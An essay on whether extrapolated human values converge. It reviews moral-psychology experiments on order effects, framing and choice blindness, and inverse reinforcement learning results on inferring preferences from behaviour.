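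If moral realism is true, people's moral beliefs are more likely to converge, because there are moral facts for everyone to discover. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the correct view might seem alien to most people, who might avoid learning it, or learn it and not care. Realism would therefore give a designer a better chance of reaching a single endpoint, but also a greater risk that the person, as they were before reflecting, would reject it.

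Their standard of success is demanding because they assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. People whose values differ slightly can therefore each regard the other's ideal future as a great loss. Under a more forgiving standard, the same free parameters could vary without much harm. Their argument is strongest against an AI that tries to make the universe as good as possible by one exact measure.

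### When agreement comes from the process

A designer worried about scattered endpoints might look for a procedure with very few of them, but participants in one forum discussion of CEV disagree about whether that would be an improvement. One supposes that there are ten trillion moral starting points and only a thousand endpoints, and concludes that the process is clearly flawed because the result depends more on the process than on the values people began with. Another sees no flaw, arguing that most attempts to find a best solution can begin from countless places and have only a few acceptable results.

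This reply is right when the correct answer does not depend on the people looking for it. Thirty children may begin a long division with thirty different guesses, and nobody objects that a good method erases their individual views by bringing them all to one answer. But extrapolation is supposed to report what its subjects value, so its answer should depend on them.

Confluence alone does not show whether the endpoint depends on the person's original values. A procedure that replaces all of a person's values with a desire for paperclips settles after one step, and every route from every starting point leads to the same endpoint. It therefore satisfies both conditions for a unique endpoint. A designer needs evidence that the endpoint depends on the person as well as evidence that it is unique.

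One way to look for such evidence is to change the procedure slightly. In the equality example, nearly everyone ends up close to 1 or 0, including people who began as convinced moderates. Suppose the arguments instead moved people halfway toward 0.8 or 0.2, rather than toward 1 or 0. The woman who began at 0.5 would now end near 0.8 or 0.2. The endpoints would change though she had not, so whoever wrote the lessons determined where the arguments led. If many different procedures that she considers reasonable led her to the same view, that would be much better evidence that the view was her own.

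A participant in the same discussion suggests that reflective equilibrium would preserve more of the person than CEV. CEV, as he reads it, changes lower desires to match higher ones, while reflective equilibrium can adjust either and so can reach consistency with smaller changes overall. Smaller changes should keep a moderate closer to where she started, but they would also leave different people, and perhaps the same person on different routes, at different endpoints. A designer may therefore have to either accept less convergence so that the result reflects its subject, or impose more of it herself.

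## Experiments on the stability of moral judgements

In the equality example, the argument the woman heard first determined what she came to value. Psychologists and philosophers have run short experiments of this kind on real people, usually with moral dilemmas instead of arguments. A changed answer in these experiments may be noise, where someone answers differently on Monday and Thursday but has the same average view over many askings. A designer can reduce noise by asking more often. It may also be a lasting change, where someone moves to a new view and keeps it. Reflection forks, in the sense of the confluence model, only if the same material in another order would have led the person to a different lasting view. A single session can show that order affects answers, but not whether the effect lasts.

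### Trolley problems in two orders

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether people's judgements of trolley problems depend on the order in which they see them. In one case, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of similar size in every group they tested. According to Schwitzgebel (2011), the groups were professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside academia.

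Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, says that people who see Push first typically condemn it and then rate Switch about as badly. Those who see Switch first typically accept it but still condemn Push. The order of the cases therefore affects judgements of Switch much more than judgements of Push.

At the end, the experimenters asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a foreseen side effect. Philosophers often use it to explain why Switch might be acceptable when Push isn't. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who had seen Push first. The experimenters had also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether bad luck makes a careless person more blameworthy. The doctrine was endorsed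 by 70% of philosophers who saw both pairs in the order that encouraged people to judge the two cases in each pair differently, and by 28% of those who saw both in the opposite order. For respondents with a philosophy PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

This result bears on both halves of the objection. All the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered, so their different principles came from the order alone. A designer who used the doctrine to correct a philosopher's verdict on Switch would be relying on a stated value that the order of the questions had helped produce.

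Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported a larger follow-up experiment in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Instead of Push, half of the participants saw Drop, a case in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The table compares the main results with those from 2012.

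| Result | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers rating Push-type and Switch-type cases alike, 2012 | 54% | 73% |
| All participants rating Push and Switch alike, 2015 | 24% | 45% |
| All participants rating Drop and Switch alike, 2015 | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophers endorsing double effect, 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers endorsing double effect, 2015 | 59% | 62% |

The effect on judgements about cases replicated, but the effect on the principle did not. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. They did find that philosophers' views on another principle, about harming people face to face, depended on whether they had read Push or Drop. The evidence that context influences abstract principles is therefore mixed, while the evidence that order influences verdicts on cases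 is fairly strong.

### Whether expertise or reflection helps

A defender of extrapolation would expect the order of the cases to matter less as people think more. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this by asking half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and making them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This reflective group spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, against 49 for the others. Reflection also made people less likely to rate the two cases alike (39%, against 54% of the others). But the experimenters found no sign that it reduced the order effect, although their test had a 95% chance of detecting even a small reduction in order's effect on the ratings of each case.

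Expertise did not reduce the order effect either. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger gap could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment were affected by the order about as much as the rest.

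Ninety-eight seconds is far less thought than CEV calls for, so the forced delay is weak evidence about long reflection. The result for specialists is more troubling because many of them had known these cases for years. The philosopher Regina Rini found it puzzling in a comment on Schwitzgebel's (2015) reply to critics. She observes that Peter Singer has written for four decades about whether a person who would save a drowning child should also give to the global poor, so he would not need to work out his answer again if asked. She thinks experts on trolley problems should likewise remember their views. Rini suggests that some of the philosophers had never formed a view, or knew that their intuitions varied and did not base any theory on them. She also doubts that a survey can identify the people with stable views, since professionals may not like to call their own opinions unstable. A few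 people, such as those who have published repeatedly on trolley problems, might therefore still be immune. Schwitzgebel also suspects this, but has no data to confirm it.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood raised a different objection. When participants judge cases one at a time, their answer to the second may change because they learned something from the first. Schwitzgebel replies that experts are unlikely to have learned anything from a familiar case that would justify the shift. He agrees with Horne and Livengood that a brief experiment probably has no lasting effect on what philosophers believe, but he argues that their judgements are unstable and may shift one way on one occasion and the other way on the next. On that reading, the experiments found noise with an identifiable cause rather than a lasting divergence in judgement.

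A fork would require an early influence to persist, and one suggestion is that this has happened to a whole field. Philosophers often discuss a variant of Switch in which the side track loops back towards the five, so the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person. Many consider it permissible to divert the boxcar. Michael Otsuka, commenting on Schwitzgebel's 2012 account, wonders whether they think so because they first met the loop alongside Switch. When he taught undergraduates a similar loop after a case like Push, most of those who gave an opinion judged the diversion impermissible. A show of hands in one class is weak evidence, and when Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers, they saw no strong relationship between the order of cases and the papers' conclusions.

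Another commenter asked what would happen if philosophers learned about the order effect and then reconsidered. The defence of extrapolation needs this experiment more than any other. Schwitzgebel did not know how it would turn out. People might discount the influence of order, or they might try harder to make their answers consistent, which he thinks partly causes the effect.

### Describing the same outcome in two ways

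Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested framing effects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Programme A would save 200 people for certain, and programme B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. In the first framing scenario they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 79% when they were described in terms of deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

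Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Taken together, the framings influenced both groups, and the slightly smaller effect among philosophers could have been chance. In separate analyses of each scenario, only the saved-or-die wording clearly affected philosophers. Laypeople also responded to whether a question about diverting a shark mentioned the five swimmers it would save or the fisherman it would kill, but Wiegmann later acknowledged that this result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once.

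Framing effects partly support the idea of correcting people's judgements. Anyone who accepts that the two descriptions are equivalent has her own reason to call at least one of her answers a mistake, so a designer can correct her without bringing in outside values. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may understand "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case both answers could be reasonable. If that were the whole explanation, the wording should have had the same effect in both scenarios, but answers to the second moved closer to an even split, probably because people were trying to be consistent with their earlier choice. Even if a person agrees that she made a mistake, though, the designer still does not know whether to correct her towards the gamble or towards the certain rescue.

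### Defending an answer one did not give

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found a problem with asking people for their reasons, as a designer who distrusts quick verdicts might do. They recruited 160 people walking through a park to complete a paper survey on either general moral principles or issues then in the Swedish news. Participants rated each statement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). When they turned back to the first page, a hidden strip of paper had come away and two of the statements now had the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should. The experimenter asked participants to read the statements aloud, summarised the position that the rating implied, and asked them to explain it.

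Sixty-nine percent of participants failed to notice at least one of the two reversals. Three independent raters, who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The undetected reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants were more likely to catch a reversal if they had given a strong rating, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

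Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these attitudes were never real, because that would mean half of the Swedish population has no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. A less drastic explanation is that people trusted the form more than their memory and defended the answer in front of them because they were asked to. That would require no change of values. Even so, if people can argue sincerely for either side of a question, a fluent defence gives a designer poor evidence that the speaker held the view before someone asked about it.

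The experimenters explained the trick at the end of each session, so nobody knows whether the new opinions would have lasted. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that in earlier experiments that secretly replaced the option a person chose, participants showed a greater liking for the substitute within seconds. If moral opinions shifted in the same way and stayed shifted, a clerical error could send a person's extrapolated values in a different direction. Showing that the shift lasts would require a second interview weeks later.

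### The same kidney decisions over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did question the same people repeatedly. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, including the patient's number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes, and the years of life that a transplant would add. Participants completed up to five sessions over as long as two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients so that people would not recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

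When a comparison was repeated, participants departed from their own more common answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly divided. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their more common answer only about 34% of the time over three sessions and 38% over five. So on the hardest comparisons, people were a little over halfway from perfect consistency to chance.

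Some of this variation was systematic. People's judgements were less stable on comparisons that their other choices suggested were difficult for them, and people who took more facts into account were less stable than those who relied on a few. Judgements were also slightly less stable when people deliberated for longer. The findings fit the equality example, in which order mattered only to someone who began near the middle. They are more reassuring for an AI that has to make easy moral choices than for one that has to find out what people think about hard ones.

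The researchers then looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and measured how far the models from different sessions agreed about new pairs of patients. Agreement declined as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. Splitting the participants at the median on both measures produced four groups:

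- 147 people gave stable answers and had stable models. They came to rely more on the facts that mattered most to them.
- 49 gave stable answers but had unstable models. They began by using more facts and simplified in a similar way.
- 55 gave unstable answers but had stable models. They went on weighing many facts in much the same manner.
- 153 were unstable on both measures. They used the most facts and changed the relative importance of those facts considerably from session to session.

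A split at the median always puts about half the people on the unstable side, so these numbers don't show how common instability is. But the groups differed in how well an AI could learn from them. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on each person's choices and tested them on choices they had held back. One kind gives each patient a score and predicts that the person will choose the patient with the higher score. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The other kind showed a similar pattern. The researchers also trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on everyone's combined answers. Its error rate differed by only 5 percentage points between the same two groups, but in all four groups it predicted individuals' choices less accurately than the personal models did.

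Models of the least stable group also became less accurate with time. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors increased significantly with distance from the training session in three of four cases, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. Constant noise would make a model about equally inaccurate on every later session, so the increase is some evidence that people's ways of deciding had drifted. However, increasing carelessness across sessions would produce the same pattern. The least stable group answered faster than the people whose answers varied but whose models did not, which makes carelessness a serious possibility.

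The simplification in the first two groups is just as hard to interpret. Participants may have grown tired and stopped reading most of the facts, in which case a designer should prefer their early answers. Or they may have worked out which facts they cared about, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone, even with hundreds of them. The designer faces the same problem as with Sunday's and Monday's preferences, but without a temptation that would help identify the mistake.

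### Agreement about which values are wiser

People may still agree on which changes of mind are improvements. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, looked for such agreement among 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and politics. Each participant decided how a chatbot should respond in one of three situations, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, and summarised their answers as a "values card" that they could edit. Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". Most said that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and those whose first answers were more ideological were no less satisfied.

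Participants then read three short stories in which an imaginary person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. People could evidently recognise an improvement they had not experienced themselves. The values also seemed to carry over between situations, since participants endorsed cards written for a different situation (38.3%) about as often as cards written for their own (38.2%).

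This is better evidence for shared standards of reflection than the trolley experiments might lead one to expect, and it comes from questions about wisdom rather than quick verdicts on cases. But GPT-4 chose the transitions and wrote the stories so that each would seem a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is open to bias from the model. The stories might therefore have produced some of the agreement. One could test this directly by showing other participants an equally skilful story about moving in the opposite direction and seeing whether they called that wiser too. The choice-blindness results are also a reason for caution about the cards, because people sometimes accept and defend a position that someone else has attributed to them.

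The shortage of loops is less informative than it seems. Eighty-five values make 3,570 possible pairs, so a graph with 100 arrows leaves most pairs unconnected and has few opportunities for loops. More importantly, a graph without loops can still have several endpoints. If people judge both mercy and fairness to be wiser than obedience, and neither to be wiser than the other, someone who follows the arrows will never go in a circle but could stop at either value. In the confluence model's terms, the study is evidence that reflection reaches an endpoint, but not that diverging routes reach the same one. Klingefjord and colleagues leave the graph without an answer where they find a real conflict that no further value resolves. They say this happens only about 4% of the time, but a fork would be found among these cases.

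Deliberative polls offer another reason for hope. Organisers survey a cross-section of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. The moral-graph study similarly gave participants a reason to consider before they voted, and 70% of them said they had learned something about other people's values. When opinions change after a good discussion, learning is a natural explanation. But to find out whether the change depends on the order in which people receive the information, organisers would need to randomly assign them to get the same briefings in different orders, then compare the groups' opinions.

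### What a test of long reflection would need

The trolley, choice-blindness, kidney and moral-graph experiments all stop long before reflection reaches an endpoint, and none of them compares two long courses of reflection that begin from the same person. One person cannot take both courses from the same starting point, so the nearest substitute is to divide several hundred people at random into two groups and give both the same arguments and experiences over several months, in opposite orders. Asking each person the same questions several times beforehand, as in the kidney study, would show how much their answers vary without any intervention. If the groups differed at the end by more than this, each could then go through the material again in the other group's order. If they then converged, this would suggest that people only need to reflect for longer. If they still differed a year later,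 this would be good evidence that the values people reach depend on the order in which they reflect.

Comparing group averages could miss some forks. If moods and chance remarks pushed half of each group towards equality and half towards liberty, the two averages would match even though every individual might have ended up with different values. Researchers would have to compare how widely people's answers had spread, and whether people who began with nearly identical answers had stayed close. An AI adviser could present the arguments and make it easy to vary their order and wording, but researchers would also have to randomise what it emphasised. Even a year-long experiment would cover only the first steps of the extrapolation CEV requires, and its participants would have ordinary memories and an ordinary amount of time to think.

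## Whether one value set can be inferred from what people do and say

The kidney researchers had hundreds of choices from each person but could not tell why some participants' ways of deciding had changed. A choice depends on both what a person values and how she decides, and an observer sees only the choice. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, have studied how much this limits what an observer can learn about a person's values.

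### Two unknowns and one observation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the problem as

π = p(R).

The policy π lists what a person would do in every situation. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much she values it. The planner p is how she gets from values to actions, including all her skills and biases. It also covers what she would have done if she had wanted something else. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her if p(R) = π. Since speaking is an action, π includes everything she would say about her values if asked.

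Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so watching her for longer cannot help. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. If an AI acts on her behalf, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one reward function is at least half the largest loss possible in that environment.

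Several pairs of values and planner fit the woman who planned on Sunday to exercise and stayed at home on Monday. In one, she has no values and the planner makes her do whatever she does. In another, she is perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. In a third, she dislikes everything she does and always picks the available action that is worst by her own values.

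The third pair applies a general trick. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function R as p would respond to −R, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If someone's behaviour fits the theory that she values her health and pursues it with ordinary human lapses, it is equally consistent with the theory that she hates being healthy and is extremely bad at avoiding it.

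### Why simpler explanations do not win

Scientists have countless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether preferring simpler explanations would work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose we have the shortest program for any pair (p, R) compatible with the exerciser's policy, π. Adding a short instruction to apply p to R gives a program for π, and a few more short instructions turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. So the absurd pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, if the programming language can express these instructions briefly. Reversing the signs of both p and R also takes only a short instruction, so we can't use simplicity to choose between R and −R. Counting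 a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the pair most people would consider sensible is much more complex than the absurd ones, a conjecture they argue for but don't prove. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as a bias. These judgements differ between cultures, and some participants in one experiment changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing arguments. So if a designer bases her theory of error on people's opinions, it could depend on the order in which those people heard the arguments.

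The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it, because an AI that can't tell whether someone wants health or its opposite is useless as an adviser. Still, the theorem doesn't rule out inferring values. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people can't have learned these from observation alone.

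### The problem with unlimited data

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion even under very favourable assumptions. In his "easy goal inference problem", a designer has unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is still far from solved.

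Extra data normally helps a machine-learning system by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the exerciser would only predict that she stays at home. An AI meant to do better than she does must also identify which parts of her behaviour to discard, and predictive accuracy doesn't help with that. Christiano therefore calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

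He does accept that simple models of error work in narrow settings. If a driver is trying to reach a destination, an AI can treat a missed turning as a mistake. This will probably not work for designing a city or running a company, because these decisions affect every part of life. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what a person wants was never well defined.

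### Three readings of a missed exercise session

Absurd planners may seem easy to dismiss, but ordinary explanations can cause the same difficulty. On Sunday, the exerciser says that she will go to Monday's session. On Monday, she stays at home. Here are three explanations of what she said and did, starting with the original one:

| Explanation | Value of going, on Sunday | Value of going, on Monday | Effect on her if someone makes her go |
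|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation: cost 6, benefit 8, with the future halved | +1 | −2 | +2 by the long-run criterion |
| New information: she expected a cost of 6 but learns on Monday that it is 10; benefit 8, no present bias | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Politeness: cost 6, benefit only 4, no present bias | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If the first explanation is right, staying at home is the error. If the second is right, she made no error, because making the plan and dropping it were both sensible given what she knew at the time. If the third is right, the mistake is in what she said on Sunday to please a friend who exercises. Going is worth −2 to her on Monday in all three cases, so even an exact measurement of how strongly she wants to stay at home would not show which explanation is right.

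The explanations call for different kinds of help. If the woman was tempted, she might benefit from a forfeit that she agrees to on Sunday. If she found the session harder than she expected, she needs an easier session or to be left alone. If she was being polite, she needs a friend who won't mind if she says no. Under the long-run criterion, she gains 2 from an AI making her go if she was tempted, and loses 2 otherwise. The AI should therefore make her go only if it accepts that criterion and is more than 50% confident that she was tempted. She loses 2 in every case if the outcome is judged by her preference on Monday.

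In daily life we could ask her. In a private conversation on Sunday we might learn that she never wanted to go, and in one on Monday that the session had turned out to be harder. These are good tests, but they depend on her being candid in private and knowing why she stayed at home. The choice-blindness experiment is a reason not to assume that she knows.

### What a change of plan proves

Even if she plans every Sunday to go on Monday and then usually stays at home, the pattern proves much less about temptation than economists had often assumed, as Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*.

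In a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about a fifth did when unexpectedly allowed to choose again. Suppose someone will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit on 80% of occasions, but will feel too full on the other 20% and prefer the healthy one by 5 units. Choosing in advance, she should pick the healthy snack, since its expected advantage is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units. She will then want to switch 80% of the time, though her preferences are consistent throughout. If 35% of participants are like her, and the other 65% have the same preferences but already know how they will feel, 48% will choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% will choose it later.

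Their main theorem concerns a finite set of options that can be placed along a line, such as amounts of work to do today. It assumes that:

- at the later time, the person's ranking may depend on her circumstances, but in each case it is strict and single-peaked, meaning that she has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction;
- the observer knows her complete ranking in advance and exactly how often each later ranking occurs.

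Under these assumptions, the data are incompatible with time-consistent expected utility only if she ranks some option y at least as high as another option x in advance, but ranks x above y in every later circumstance. Time-consistent here means that she knows the true probabilities of the different circumstances and ranks options in advance by their expected later utility. If the observer sees only part of her rankings, he must also look for longer cycles of conflicting rankings. For options with no natural order, a more general theorem applies, based on comparing lotteries over the options instead of single pairs.

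With only two options, every strict ranking is single-peaked, so the theorem applies to the exerciser. If she plans to go every week but goes on only one Monday in ten, her choices can still be consistent. Going might be worth −2 on nine Mondays and +20 on the tenth, for an average of +0.2. An observer who finds +20 far too high can rule it out only by assuming something about how much she values exercise, which is what the observer was trying to learn.

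A longer list of options doesn't necessarily help. Strack and Taubinsky imagine someone who plans to divide her resources equally between two later periods. When the first period arrives, she is equally likely to keep 5/7 or 1/3 of them for that period. They assume a specific utility function and that her average needs are the same in both periods. If she learns about each period's needs only when it begins, the data imply strong present bias, with a β of 2/3. If she learns about them one period earlier, the same data imply a β of 1.2, so she gives the future extra weight. Under an assumption between these two, the data imply that she is consistent.

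This argument doesn't show that people are consistent, because if a person's later ranking ever differs from her earlier one, the data are also compatible with time inconsistency. If the exerciser stays at home every Monday, the observer can rule out time consistency but still can't conclude that she was tempted. She may expect a cost of 6 every week and find each time that it is 10. Strack and Taubinsky's definition of consistency rules out such persistent prediction errors as well as temptation.

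The journal version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026), concludes that experiments of this kind need stronger assumptions than researchers may have appreciated. As a remedy, it proposes asking people how much they would pay for the option they prefer. Suppose a person would pay $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. Later, she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack on 80% of occasions and $5 for the healthy one on the other 20%, so on average the healthy snack is worth only $0.20 more to her. If hunger does not affect how much she values money received much later, her preferences are inconsistent, because the $1 she would pay in advance should equal that $0.20 average. The method works well for snacks, because hunger probably has little effect on how much someone values a dollar next month. It is much less convincing for a religious conversion or becoming a parent, which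 could change how much every dollar matters to her.

### When the observer already knows the bias

Even if a designer knows how present-biased the exerciser is, he still has to infer her costs and benefits from her choices to apply the long-run criterion. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that her choices generally don't contain enough information to do this.

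Skalse and Abate consider environments with finitely many states and actions, in which every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. A discount function gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and each later reward a weight that depends on how far away it is. The probability that the person picks an action increases exponentially with its value to her, so she doesn't always take the best one. Skalse and Abate model naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers separately. For naive and sophisticated choosers, they find that two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, switching from one function to the other changes the value of every available action by the same amount.

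For all three kinds of chooser, a designer may observe a person who uses one discount function and want to know what she would do with another. If the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away, then for every reward function there is another that leads to the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the second discount function. This ambiguity arises in every environment of this kind where the person's choices can affect her chance of reaching some state before the end. If the functions agree about the first step but differ at a later step that she could reach, it arises in at least some environments. A similar result applies to a designer who wants the best policy under constant discounting.

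For example, suppose the designer knows that the exerciser halves future benefits and observes that going to the gym on Monday is worth −2 to her. This fits an effort of 6 and a later benefit of 8, since −6 + 4 = −2, but it also fits an effort of 2 and no benefit. Without present bias, she should go in the first case, where the session is worth +2, and stay at home in the second, where it is worth −2. Suppose she is naive and also bought a gym membership on Sunday. She may have expected some benefit from exercising, or buying the membership may have pleased her for its own sake. One extra unit of such pleasure would explain the purchase equally well.

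Skalse and Abate show that a misleading reward function always exists under these conditions, but not that a learning system would choose it. A designer could reject the second explanation if he already knew that she weighs the effort at about 6, or if he had watched her pay for other things that improve her health. Both approaches rely on further assumptions about her values or how they carry over between situations. Knowing how someone discounts the future is therefore not enough to infer what she would want without that bias.

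### What added assumptions buy

Assumptions about how people plan can make it possible to infer what they want. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model a person as someone who plans for a while, acts and then plans again. With this assumption, their system can infer a goal even from actions that fail to achieve it. For example, a man who walks confidently up to a locked door probably wants something on the other side, and the system can help him without assuming that he wanted to reach a locked door.

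When the model leaves out one of a person's biases, the system may attribute the effects of that bias to her values. If the designer omits present bias, the system interprets every workout the exerciser skips on a Monday as evidence that she cares little about her health. Including present bias when she has none causes the opposite error, because the system then interprets every sensible change of plan as giving in to temptation. A list of known biases is therefore most useful for tasks where we already have a good idea of what people want, and least useful for the unfamiliar questions that extrapolation is supposed to answer.

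Regret could also give a designer helpful evidence. If the exerciser stayed at home because she was tempted, she will probably regret it, but if she stayed because the session was harder than she had expected, she may be glad she did. However, regret can be misguided, and people sometimes express it just to be polite. A woman who agreed to exercise only to please a friend may tell the friend afterwards that she is sorry she missed it.

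Stated meta-preferences have a similar problem. If the exerciser says she wants to become someone who keeps her plans, this supports treating Monday's choice as a mistake. But she might say this because she was tempted or wants her friend's approval, and her statement is part of the policy the designer is trying to explain. Huck's wish to be a better boy shows that even a sincere meta-preference can be a bad guide. The designer can decide to give such statements extra weight, but the statements can't justify that decision.

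Information about how a person reached a decision can reveal more about her values than further observation of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent Bob beat her, but he is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposite in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If we could see whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner, we could tell which goal she had.

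Similarly, looking inside the exerciser's mind might show whether she expected a benefit of 8 or 4 when she spoke on Sunday, and whether she had learned on Monday that the cost was 10. This could separate all three explanations, which is an advantage for proposals like CEV, in which the AI can study minds as well as behaviour. But someone still has to work out which patterns in her brain represent the benefit and which the cost. And even if the evidence confirms that she was tempted, it doesn't establish that her Sunday preference should prevail.

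### Armstrong's plan for combining preferences

Armstrong has since tried to build a complete set of values from evidence of this kind. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his plan, in which people supply the right assumptions and a method of combining the results, and the AI does most of the inference. His main assumption is that preferences exist in people's mental models of the world. For example, a man who imagines walking down a dark alley and being mugged, and prefers a version in which he takes another road, has a "partial preference" between two situations that differ in one respect.

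The AI would collect these partial preferences and their strengths at a particular time. Because nobody has every relevant thought in mind at once, it would also work out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change her views. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and add them up, weighted by strength. Meta-preferences would raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern, so a vague wish to be more disciplined might not outweigh the exerciser's strong dislike of effort.

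This plan avoids the theorem about behaviour because it uses the mental process that produced the behaviour. It also answers the complaint that designers must give a person's present wishes either full authority or none, since every wish counts to some degree. But the answer depends on the rules for measuring and combining the wishes. Armstrong acknowledges that the synthesis can be done in many ways. He hopes that the differences won't matter much and that every version will avoid disasters, so he aims for an adequate set of values rather than a uniquely correct one.

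Extending the preferences is probably the hardest step. One commenter on the plan values positive conscious experiences but doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong replied that this problem belongs to an earlier stage, where the AI works out what people's concepts refer to, and he agreed that standard machine learning can't yet solve it. Moving the problem to that stage still leaves the commenter's values undefined for unfamiliar minds, and this gap could matter enormously in a future full of them.

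Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies his procedure to a simple, artificial agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and produces a single utility function. This shows that such a synthesis is possible in a simple case. Working through the example led Armstrong to suspect that there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than his own. If two reasonable methods of combining a person's preferences gave different results, though, those preferences alone would not determine which result was hers.

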